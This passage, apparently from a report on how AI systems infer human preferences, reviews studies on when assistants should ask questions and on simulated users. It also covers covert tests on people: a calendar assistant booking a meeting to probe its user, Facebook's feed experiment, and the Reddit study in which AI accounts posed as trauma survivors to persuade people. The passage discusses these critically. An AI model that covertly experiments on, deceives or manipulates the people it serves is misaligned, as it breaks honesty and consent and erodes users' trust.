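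The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better in every subject, though the study was too small to establish this for the bread question. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph. This is good evidence that a language model can usefully interview real people, but GPT-4 chose its questions by following an instruction to be informative, without calculating information gain or the value of an answer.

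### Calculating which question to ask

BED-LLM adds a calculation of each question's expected information gain. First, a language model lists hypotheses that fit the conversation so far, and the system discards any that contradict an earlier answer and gives the rest equal probability. The model then writes several multiple-choice questions and estimates how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis. The system uses these estimates to compute the expected information gain of each question and asks the one with the highest.

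Choudhury and colleagues tested it on 20 Questions with 100 targets in each of three categories. These are the success rates with GPT-4o:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model just asks | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Ask whatever splits the hypotheses most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question by judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM without discarding contradicted hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
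| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Across six models, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over just asking. The fourth row shows how much checking the hypotheses matters. Without these checks, the models kept proposing candidates that earlier answers had ruled out, and they settled on a few candidates too soon.

People's tastes are vaguer than the identity of an animal. In a second experiment, the system asked five questions about a simulated user's taste in films and then recommended ten. BED-LLM's recommendations earned higher ratings than those of a model that simply asked questions, but the advantage was smaller than in the game. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did not improve the recommendations. An answer can be hard to predict and still reveal nothing about someone's taste in films, as with a question about their favourite ice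 cream.

### Deciding whether to ask at all

BED-LLM chooses which question to ask, but not whether to ask or act. Many systems make that decision with a confidence threshold, asking until they are, say, 90% sure. With this rule, the calendar assistant would ask about mornings even if the penalty for an unwanted block were 1 instead of 5, in which case the answer wouldn't matter.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) replace the threshold with the formula above. A language model estimates the probabilities, generates possible answers to each question, and asks the most valuable question only if its value exceeds a set penalty for asking. They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping from vague requests. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. Without task-specific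 tuning, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that also accounts for what happens if the system acts and the user corrects it. In the paper's question-answering experiment, a language model writes five hypotheses about what the user meant, scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and turns the scores into probabilities. It then writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under every hypothesis, updates the probabilities, drafts a response and estimates how well that response would satisfy the user. REVOIR penalizes long messages, and it asks the best question if the estimated value of doing so is higher than that of acting immediately.

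When users can correct a mistake, acting has an extra benefit, because a correction is also informative. REVOIR takes the chance of a correction to be 1 minus the probability of its leading hypothesis, which would be 0.45 for the calendar assistant. (The paper uses "value of information" for the expected value after an answer, before subtracting the value of acting now. REVOIR makes the same comparison when it decides.)

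The first test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions. A language model played the user and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using each method's highest-scoring setting.

| Method | Questions | Score | Questions and corrections, if users can correct | Score |
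|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Reason step by step, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| REVOIR, but maximising information gain | 5.3 | 0.54 | 6.9 | 0.58 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.57 |
| Rephrase the correct answer | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |

Without corrections, REVOIR barely improved on a model that simply reasoned about whether to ask. Its advantage appeared when users could correct it, as it then needed fewer exchanges in total while the other methods needed more. The version that maximised information gain scored slightly higher but took almost twice as many exchanges, because it kept asking questions after further certainty had stopped improving the answer.

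More reasoning didn't reliably help a model decide when to ask. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions, apparently because it spent the extra effort on composing its answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat all the question-asking methods by listing the actors from several versions of the film at once. This approach benefited from scoring that didn't penalise length, but covering two plausible readings can be kinder to the user than asking which one they meant, although an assistant can't do that when it has to book one flight.

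In the second test, where each choice mattered more, an assistant in a simulated kitchen had to cook meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had not seen before. A rival assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions. REVOIR asked far fewer questions than either rival, but even its best version left more than two-fifths of the preferences unmet.

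### Too many interruptions

People also differ in how much they want a system to ask. Some may want to approve every step of a task, while others find a second confirmation irritating. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants could pick up such preferences without being told. They defined 31 settings, covering matters such as how often to confirm, whether to collect details at the start and how to handle errors. A language model played a user with one of these settings and revealed it only through its manner. For instance, a user in a hurry might give the whole task in one terse message.

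Four models each attempted 283 tasks under two conditions. In one, they saw an earlier conversation with the user and an instruction to infer preferences from it. In the other, they saw neither. Seeing both raised the average score for matching the user's preferences from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5. Gemini 3 Flash improved most, from 3.14 to 4.15, while Kimi K2 improved only from 3.32 to 3.46. The models also did slightly better on the tasks themselves. Because the models saw the conversation and the instruction together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

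An assistant can therefore learn the cost of a question for each user. If the calendar user ignored questions or replied curtly, that would suggest raising the cost above 0.63, and the assistant should then stop asking about her mornings. It should not read her silence as a "yes".

### Misleading answers

The calculations so far assume that the system has a correct model of how people would answer if each hypothesis were true. This choice model can be wrong in the same ways as a model of behaviour.

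Wording is one source of error. "Shall I keep your mornings free?" proposes a single solution and makes it easy to agree. If politeness made the user say yes 95% of the time under every hypothesis, the answer would carry no information. But an assistant that expected a yes 60% of the time under C and M would treat one as evidence for F. "Would you rather change the time of these meetings or have fewer of them?" at least offers an answer to someone whose problem is the colleague.

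Questions about private matters invite evasion. Suppose the assistant asks, "Are you avoiding this colleague?" If she always tells the truth, the question yields 0.97 bits and is worth 1.95, more than either of the earlier queries. If she would admit it only one time in ten, it yields 0.05 bits and is worth 0.20. In the worst case, the assistant expects honesty and gets a denial. It would then rule out C and raise the probability of F to 0.90, although allowing for evasion would put it at only 0.57. The assistant would block her mornings with unwarranted confidence.

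The question about the colleague also tells her that the assistant has been drawing conclusions about her working relationships. She can't unlearn that, and others will learn it too if the question appears on a shared screen. None of the formulas above penalizes a question for this unless the designer adds a penalty. Often a less revealing question will do. To help decide what to do with the meetings, the assistant can ask whether the afternoon would suit her better, without mentioning its suspicion. Asking about the colleague openly at least lets her see the guess and reject it, which a covert test would not.

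Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a milder kind of evasion by making the simulated user brush off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still performed well, even when the user dismissed a much larger share of the questions, while models that relied on step-by-step reasoning alone gave worse answers. But the experiment didn't include polite "yes" answers from someone who means no, which look exactly like real ones, whereas a brush-off is easy to recognise as uninformative.

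A person may also have no settled preference until a question prompts one. Li, Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people may not clearly and completely understand their own preferences, especially on technical subjects. In the GATE study, one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu" a few minutes later. A system that treated the first statement as a firm rule would have rejected an address the participant was happy with. Asking about concrete examples can expose such conflicts before the system acts.

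The same study tested whether the interviews had changed people's judgements. On each test question, roughly the same share of people said yes whether they had talked to GPT-4 or written a paragraph. This is evidence against a large shift in one direction, but the comparison would not detect opposite changes in different people that cancelled out, or an effect that interviews and paragraph-writing shared.

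### Simulated users

GATE's main results came from real people. In the tests of BED-LLM, REVOIR and *PrefIx*, language models played the users, which makes thousands of conversations affordable but removes much of what makes asking difficult. In the film experiment, the model playing each user worked from a paragraph describing someone's tastes, so the preferences were already in words before the first question. A simulated user like this can't make up a preference on the spot unless the designer tells it to.

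The instructions can also make simulated users unnaturally cooperative or unnaturally strict. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instructs one simulated user to answer only the one point the assistant asks about, push back on vague questions and stay under 20 words. If the assistant asks for more details, the simulated user must reply with something like "What specifically do you need?" A real person would often just explain, so the script rewards narrow questions and makes open ones look worse than they might be in practice.

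Some researchers have compared the simulations with people. In the GATE study, GPT-4 imitated participants well on articles and email addresses but not on the ethics of stealing bread. For REVOIR, annotators read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in most of those cases both were satisfied. People accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, and the simulated user accepted 7 of the 15 that people rejected. The simulated user was therefore unreliable at judging dissatisfaction, which determines whether a correction follows. This weakens REVOIR's most distinctive result, the saving when users can correct it.

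*PrefIx* also used language models to rate the conversations, and these were the same four models it was testing. Five volunteers rated 20 of the conversations, and their scores correlated with the models' scores between 0.52 and 0.78, depending on the quality being rated. That supports using the automated ratings to compare assistants, but the volunteers were reading conversations they hadn't taken part in, so the assistants' questions didn't interrupt their own work.

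The burden of answering questions is even harder to simulate. Dong and colleagues set a fixed penalty per question, and REVOIR penalized words above a budget in one test and applied a penalty of 0.0005 per question in the other. The designers chose these numbers, and a simulated user loses no time by answering. Someone building the calendar assistant would have to find out from its actual users whether the burden of a question is more or less than 0.63.

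## Testing a guess by acting on the person

The calendar user can evade a question about her colleague only if she knows she is being asked. If the assistant books a meeting to see how she reacts, it gets evidence without asking her anything. Information gain and value of information are calculated the same way for this test as for a question, using only the possible responses and the probability of each under each hypothesis, so a declined meeting can count as evidence just as a spoken "no" can. A system that values information therefore has an incentive to experiment on people unless its designer counteracts it.

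### A car that edges into the next lane

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, programmed a simulated self-driving car to find out whether another driver was paying attention. While the car keeps to its own lane, attentive and distracted drivers behave much alike. If it edges towards the other driver's lane, an attentive driver reacts and a distracted one may not. At each step, the car tries to maximise this sum:

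entropy before − entropy after + λ × ordinary driving reward

The first part is the information the car gains about the driver. The ordinary reward covers the car's other aims, above all avoiding collisions, and λ sets how much they count. Suppose the car starts out thinking the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and that an attentive driver would slow down 90% of the time when the car edges over, against 20% for a distracted one. Edging over then yields about 0.40 bits of information, while staying in lane yields none if both kinds of driver would carry on as before.

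To plan, the car has to predict how each kind of driver would react. Sadigh and colleagues learned a driver's reward function from simulator demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. For each candidate manoeuvre, the car works out what both drivers would do over the next few moments and how far their reactions would shift its probabilities. It starts on the best plan, updates its belief with Bayes' rule and a noisy-rational choice model, and then plans again. It did this in three situations:

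| Test action | Attentive driver | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|
| Edge towards the driver's lane on a highway | Slows down or speeds up to avoid the car | Keeps the same speed and gets closer |
| Brake in front of the driver | Slows down | Struggles to keep a safe distance |
| Inch forward at an intersection | Slows down | Does not slow down |

Eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26 then drove alongside the car in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They watched the road in some runs and played a phone game in others. The car's estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These averages include both runs in which the car probed the driver and runs in which it only watched. Probing made the estimates more accurate for both attentive and distracted drivers. This is good evidence that such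 manoeuvres can extract information from real people, although the sample was tiny and the phone game made the distraction unusually clear-cut.

The manoeuvre tests whether the driver is paying attention, and it is most dangerous when the driver isn't. In the study, when drivers were distracted, the ordinary driving reward made the car return to its own lane, brake less sharply, or stop and even back away from the intersection. That protection depends on λ, which Sadigh and colleagues chose by experiment, and on the car detecting the danger in time.

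They also assumed that the driver's state stays fixed during the encounter. They acknowledge that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when the car probes her, in which case the car would be measuring aggression it had caused. They did not test whether people accept being probed. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises a related problem for cars that can also talk. Such a car can explain a manoeuvre or prepare the driver to take control, then adapt to the response, so it helps produce the behaviour it uses to infer the driver's state.

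The method for testing a person's attention also applies to preferences. Sadigh and colleagues expect that a robot sharing control with a person could commit to one goal to see whether the person objects.

### The assistant books a meeting

The calendar assistant can do something similar to find out whether its user wants her mornings free (F), is avoiding the colleague (C) or has a medical appointment (M). Proposing an afternoon meeting with the colleague would distinguish C from F and M. Suppose she would decline it with probability 0.9 under C and 0.1 under either F or M.

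| | Before the test | If she declines | If she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this response | | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| F | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| M | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Value of blocking her mornings | 3.23 | −3.01 | 7.60 |

If she declines, the assistant leaves her mornings alone and gets 0. If she accepts, it blocks them. Averaged over both responses, the test yields about 0.51 bits and is worth about 1.24. Here it is beside the questions that the assistant could have asked:

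| Option | Information in bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "Shall I keep your mornings free?" | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Ask whether she is avoiding the colleague, if she always tells the truth | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| Ask the same, if she would admit it one time in ten | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Book the afternoon meeting | 0.51 | 1.24 |

An assistant that maximises either number will choose the covert test over the open question about her mornings, and over the direct question if it expects her to evade it. On these figures, asking directly is worth more only if she would admit to avoiding the colleague at least 64% of the time. She is less likely to admit something the more private it is, so the plain objective favours covert tests most strongly where people would most object to them.

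The result depends on the assumed reactions. Suppose she is often busy in the afternoon and would decline 40% of such meetings under F and M. The test would still yield 0.20 bits, but it would be worth nothing, because blocking her mornings would remain the best plan even after a refusal. If the assistant still assumed 10%, one refusal would raise its probability for C to 0.85 instead of the correct 0.59.

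The calculation also assumes that the test does no harm. If an unwanted booking that she has to decline does 1.5 units of harm, the test does 0.62 units on average, just enough to make asking about her mornings the better choice if asking has no downside. The colleague receives an invitation and perhaps a refusal, but he isn't one of the assistant's principals, so the objective leaves out the effect on him unless the designer includes it. The objective also leaves out what happens if she discovers the test. She might stop trusting the assistant's bookings, or start choosing her responses with the assistant in mind, which would make her later behaviour harder to interpret.

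### Recommending what someone probably won't like

A film service that recommends only what a viewer already watches will never collect evidence about what else she would enjoy. Trying other films is called exploration, and using the data already collected is called exploitation. The standard model of this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The driving study has the same trade-off, and Sadigh and colleagues point to research on recommender systems for better ways to adjust λ over time.

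One common bandit rule, the upper confidence bound, gives each option a score and picks the highest:

score = average success so far + √(2 × ln *t* ÷ *n*)

Here *t* is the number of recommendations so far and *n* is how many of them were of this option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the service tries the option more often. Suppose a viewer has had 100 recommendations:

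| Genre | Recommended | Watched | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrillers | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Documentaries | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Musicals | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.26 |

The rule picks a musical, although she has watched musicals less often than anything else it offered. If she ignored every one, it would recommend six in a row before trying a documentary. The rule experiments because the bonus favors uncertain options. It contains no hypothesis about why she likes or dislikes musicals, and no designer has to program it to test her. It also treats her chance of watching each genre as fixed, whatever it recommends, although six unwanted musicals might put her off the genre or the service.

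In an A/B test, a designer assigns two versions at random and compares the results. Companies usually divide their users into groups, but an assistant can also test a single person, for example by tossing a coin each day to decide whether to send a reminder at nine or at four. Suppose the user acts on six of ten morning reminders and four of ten afternoon ones. If she had an even chance of acting on any reminder, whatever the time, a gap at least this wide would still appear about half the time. A test on one person therefore has to run for a long time or provoke a strong reaction. A company with hundreds of thousands of users can detect effects too small for any individual to notice.

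### Facebook's News Feed

Facebook ran a test on that scale from 11 to 18 January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock studied whether the emotions in friends' posts affect what people write, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Their experiment covered 689,003 users, who did not know they were taking part.

For one group of users, Facebook hid some friends' posts that contained at least one positive word, and for another, some that contained at least one negative word. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID. The posts remained visible on the friends' own pages. For comparison groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted emotional words in what the users posted.

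| Posts that Facebook reduced | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points (*d* = 0.02) | +0.04 points (*d* = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (*d* = 0.008) | −0.07 points (*d* = 0.02) |

The figure *d* is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, and these are far smaller. The largest amounts to about one word in a thousand. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock replied that even *d* = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. But word-counting software does not measure moods, because a person who sees fewer cheerful posts may write less cheerfully without feeling any worse.

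The paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After public criticism, the journal did not withdraw the paper, but its editor-in-chief, Verma, published a formal note of concern, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US policy on human research, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

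The paper describes the experiment as one of the tests that Facebook continually runs on its ranking system. Facebook was already varying people's feeds to see what held their attention, so it could study emotions with the same tools.

### The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich inferred facts about individuals and tailored messages to them. They worked in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted arguments written by language models without telling anyone.

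According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a program randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used a language model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The third treatment used replies from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, a language model chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay to make the timing look natural.

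| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.18 | 0.13–0.25 |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12–0.23 |
| Trained on past successes | 0.09 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Human comments, for comparison | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |

The inferred traits added no clear benefit. The gap between personalised and generic AI replies was 0.01, which could easily be chance. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, writes that personalisation substantially improved persuasion and made replies up to six times as persuasive as human ones. But the sixfold figure compares personalised AI replies with human replies, so it doesn't show how much personalisation contributed.

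The comparison with people also has problems. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it discarded posts that were later deleted. If being persuaded or annoyed made people more likely to delete a post, the rates are biased. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the study did not control for other bots and trolls, and that the researchers never sought approval for the switch to personalised replies.

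Many of the replies also contained lies about who was writing. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them, and found that 42.9% included a claim to an identity or personal experience. One account posed as a sexual assault survivor and another as a trauma counsellor. A delta awarded to such a comment may reflect sympathy for an invented person, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from the arguments.

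The team contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reported that the company also prepared formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants "as much as possible" and to follow Reddit's rules, but NBC Miami reported that this advice was not binding. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. The researchers decided not to publish.

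### From testing influence to testing preferences

Facebook measured whether changing the feed changed what people wrote, and the Zurich team measured whether an argument changed what people said they believed. Neither tried to find out what people wanted, so their results don't show how accurately a covert test can infer a preference.

The calendar test uses the same method as both experiments, in which a system changed something in a person's surroundings and recorded the reaction, while the person took the situation at face value. The record can be used to understand the person or to influence them. If the user accepts more meetings when the invitation mentions a deadline, the assistant may have learned that she cares about deadlines, or only how to make her accept. The Facebook result shows that an intervention can shift behaviour slightly even when nobody notices it, so a test may affect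 what it is meant to measure.

Secret influence isn't necessarily powerful. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. It moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, or about 21 points. Posters on r/ChangeMyView had asked for counterarguments, so their situation was closer to the open conversation. The case against covert tests therefore can't rest only on large effects, but even a test that changes nobody's mind uses people in a way they haven't agreed to.

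### Is every interaction an experiment?

A defender of such tests might answer that every interaction is an experiment. Facebook has to show posts in some order, and any order will affect people. A film service learns from whatever it recommends, whether a thriller or a musical. An assistant that refuses to test anything still affects its user, because it may act on a wrong guess for years. If all this is acceptable without special permission, the defender could argue, then so is scheduling one more afternoon meeting as a test.

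This is a good argument against drawing a sharp line between acting and testing, but it doesn't follow that all interactions are equally acceptable. Recommending a thriller makes sense even if the service learns nothing from it, whereas booking the afternoon meeting makes sense only as a way to see what the calendar assistant's user does. A designer can check whether an action is intended as a test without speculating about the machine's mind. They can remove the information term from the objective and see whether the action changes. In the driving study, the car without that term stayed in its lane. The check is harder to run on a system that has learned to explore through training on long-term rewards, since there may be no separate term to remove.

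The cases also differ in consent. The Zurich researchers stressed that people on r/ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their views, but the community's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Members had therefore agreed to be persuaded by each other, not by an AI posing as a member. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the moderators were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They objected to this team because it did not ask and was "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data". They contrasted the team with OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the community's discussions. Facebook's users had at least agreed to its general terms, but accepting those to open an account is weak evidence that they would accept an experiment on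 their emotions.

The stakes of a test also matter, as does whether its effects can be undone. Suggesting a musical that a viewer can skip is less serious than risking a collision, which nobody can undo. A calendar entry is easy to delete, but the colleague will already have seen the refusal. The people running a test are also poorly placed to judge its stakes alone. The university called the risks of the Reddit study minimal, although some members had presumably confided in, or argued with, an invented trauma survivor. The information scientist Casey Fiesler said that deceiving people without their consent was not "low risk".

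Routine variation in recommendations can meet all of these criteria if the stakes are low and users know that it happens. The afternoon meeting does worse because, although it would cause little harm if it went wrong, its only purpose is to learn something private that the user has not agreed to reveal.

### When telling people spoils the test

The obvious remedy is to tell people about the test, but sometimes this stops it from working. If the assistant told the user that it was booking the meeting to see whether she was avoiding her colleague, she might accept just to avoid giving that impression. Suppose this cut her chance of declining under C from 0.9 to 0.2. The test would then yield only 0.01 bits instead of 0.51. Similarly, a distracted driver who hears that the car is about to test her attention will probably look up. That is good for road safety, which suggests that a warning may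 sometimes be better than a measurement.

The Zurich team used this argument, saying that disclosure would have made their study "unfeasible". They also had a scientific reason for secrecy, since participants in earlier studies were paid volunteers who knew that researchers were watching and may have behaved differently. But disclosure doesn't always have much effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI argued against participants' conspiracy beliefs. Belief fell by 9.1 points even when the researchers had warned participants that the AI would try to persuade them. The warning reduced the AI's effect by an estimated 1.8 points, though the data were compatible with anything from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. These participants were responding to evidence, and the warning didn't change that evidence. A calendar user who wants to hide something has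 a reason to change her behaviour, so the finding may not apply to her.

Researchers can also get consent without revealing every detail. In the experiments behind *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate. Anyone exposed to potentially false claims went through a corrective debriefing before leaving. One reader of the Retraction Watch article suggested a similar approach for communities, citing the ethicist Sissela Bok's point that a society can approve a type of secret, such as war plans, without hearing each one. Under that approach, the r/ChangeMyView researchers could have asked the community whether it would allow deceptive posts for research in general. The reader expected the members to refuse, but argued that this was no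 excuse for not asking.

An assistant could ask its user once for permission to try different meeting times, then tell her about each trial once it was over. The trials would still be informative because she wouldn't know at the time which bookings were tests. But that permission wouldn't cover testing whether she avoids her colleague. The assistant would have to describe that kind of test clearly enough for her to refuse it, and the description might reveal what the assistant suspects.

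## Why behaviour can support the wrong conclusion

So far the calendar assistant has seen its user decline only morning meetings with one colleague. It needs more data, such as her response to a meeting with someone else or at another time. But it could watch her for years and still be wrong. If two accounts of what she wants predict the same behaviour in every situation, nothing she does can favour one over the other, and her preferences are not identifiable. The assistant may also rely on a model of how she chooses that doesn't fit her, a mistake called misspecification. More data can then make it more confident in the wrong answer.

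### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

As the commuter's routes showed, a system that assumes perfect choices can never rule out a reward of zero for everything, but one that allows for mistakes can. If the commuter's rewards were all zero, the noisy-rational formula would predict that she takes each of her three routes a third of the time. The weights that fitted her behaviour make her choices over the ten mornings about 19 times as probable as zero rewards do.

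Other changes to a reward function are harder to detect. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. So does potential shaping, which pays a person for entering a state and charges her for leaving it:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ can assign any number to each state. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for a café on the commuter's way to work and 0 everywhere else. She gains 9 by entering the café and loses 10 by leaving it one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 9, so the two cancel and an observer can't tell from her behaviour whether the bonus exists.

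Behaviour also doesn't show how someone values each outcome of a gamble. If a road leads to a free parking space half the time, the commuter will act the same whether finding a space is worth 2 points and not finding one is worth 0, or both are worth 1.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the only changes that preserve the ranking of all policies are rescaling, potential shaping, such shifts between chance outcomes, and combinations of these. As long as the person's situation stays the same, this ambiguity is harmless, because a system would make the same plans with any of these reward functions. But if the city builds a car park and a space becomes certain, the road is worth 2 points under one account and still 1 under the other. None of the standard choice models can guarantee correct plans after a change like this, even if the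 model describes the person perfectly. Skalse and Abate report that Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 how combining observations of people in more than one environment narrows the range of possible reward functions.

Someone who sometimes makes mistakes also reveals more about their preferences than someone who always chooses the best option. If the commuter always took route B, nobody could tell which of the other two she liked less. Under the noisy-rational model, her occasional trips on A and C indicate which of them she prefers, and with unlimited data they would reveal her full ranking.

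### One set of choices, several explanations

All these methods assume that people at least tend to choose what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a system could infer without that assumption. It treats behaviour as the result of applying a planner to a reward function. The reward function represents what a person wants, and the planner turns those wants into actions, with all her biases and limitations included. The system sees only the behaviour and has to work out both.

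At least three combinations explain why the calendar user declines morning meetings:

| Planner | What she wants | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best option | Free mornings | Block out her mornings |
| Perverse: picks the worst option | Full mornings | Fill her mornings with meetings |
| Indifferent: declines whatever the reward | Nothing in particular | Nothing makes any difference to her |

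The noisy-rational formula contains the same ambiguity. If declining is worth 1 unit more to her and β is 1, she declines with probability 0.73. If declining is worth 1 unit less and β is −1, the probability is still 0.73, because it depends only on the product of β and the difference in value. Designers exclude the second explanation by requiring β to be zero or greater, but no observation of her behaviour supports that rule.

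Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system can already predict what the person would do in every situation, so test actions would add no information. Even with this information, any reward function can be made to fit the person's behaviour by pairing it with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Whatever the system does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

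A person's beliefs can create a similar puzzle even if her planning is sound. In the paper's poker example, Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. He has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think four tens unlikely, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even interpreting how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards requires many assumptions about how people work.

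### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit a person will together generate her behaviour. A program that describes the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program that describes the behaviour.
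2. A few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into an indifferent planner with a reward of zero. That account is therefore about as simple as any account that fits.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the correct account produces the perverse one. This takes hardly any extra code, so simplicity can't separate what she wants from its opposite.
4. The correct account must also say how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Her behaviour alone doesn't settle this, so the correct account is probably longer than the indifferent one.

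The last step is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, a case of anchoring bias. A full account of a person must say how strongly this bias affects her, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and individuals have changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one of these judgements adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

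The programming language determines which account in the third step needs the minus sign. So although the sign makes a program longer, a strict preference for short programs can't by itself pick out the correct account. One could invent a language in which the correct account is the shortest possible program, but only by building in the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's results hold for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, and they found that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

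### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that preference inference is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions, because they concern what people are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A very simple example is the assumption that β is not negative. A designer could also have a system start by assuming noisy rationality and then learn how a person departs from it. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the choice model and the reward function in two separate steps, and met significant practical difficulties.

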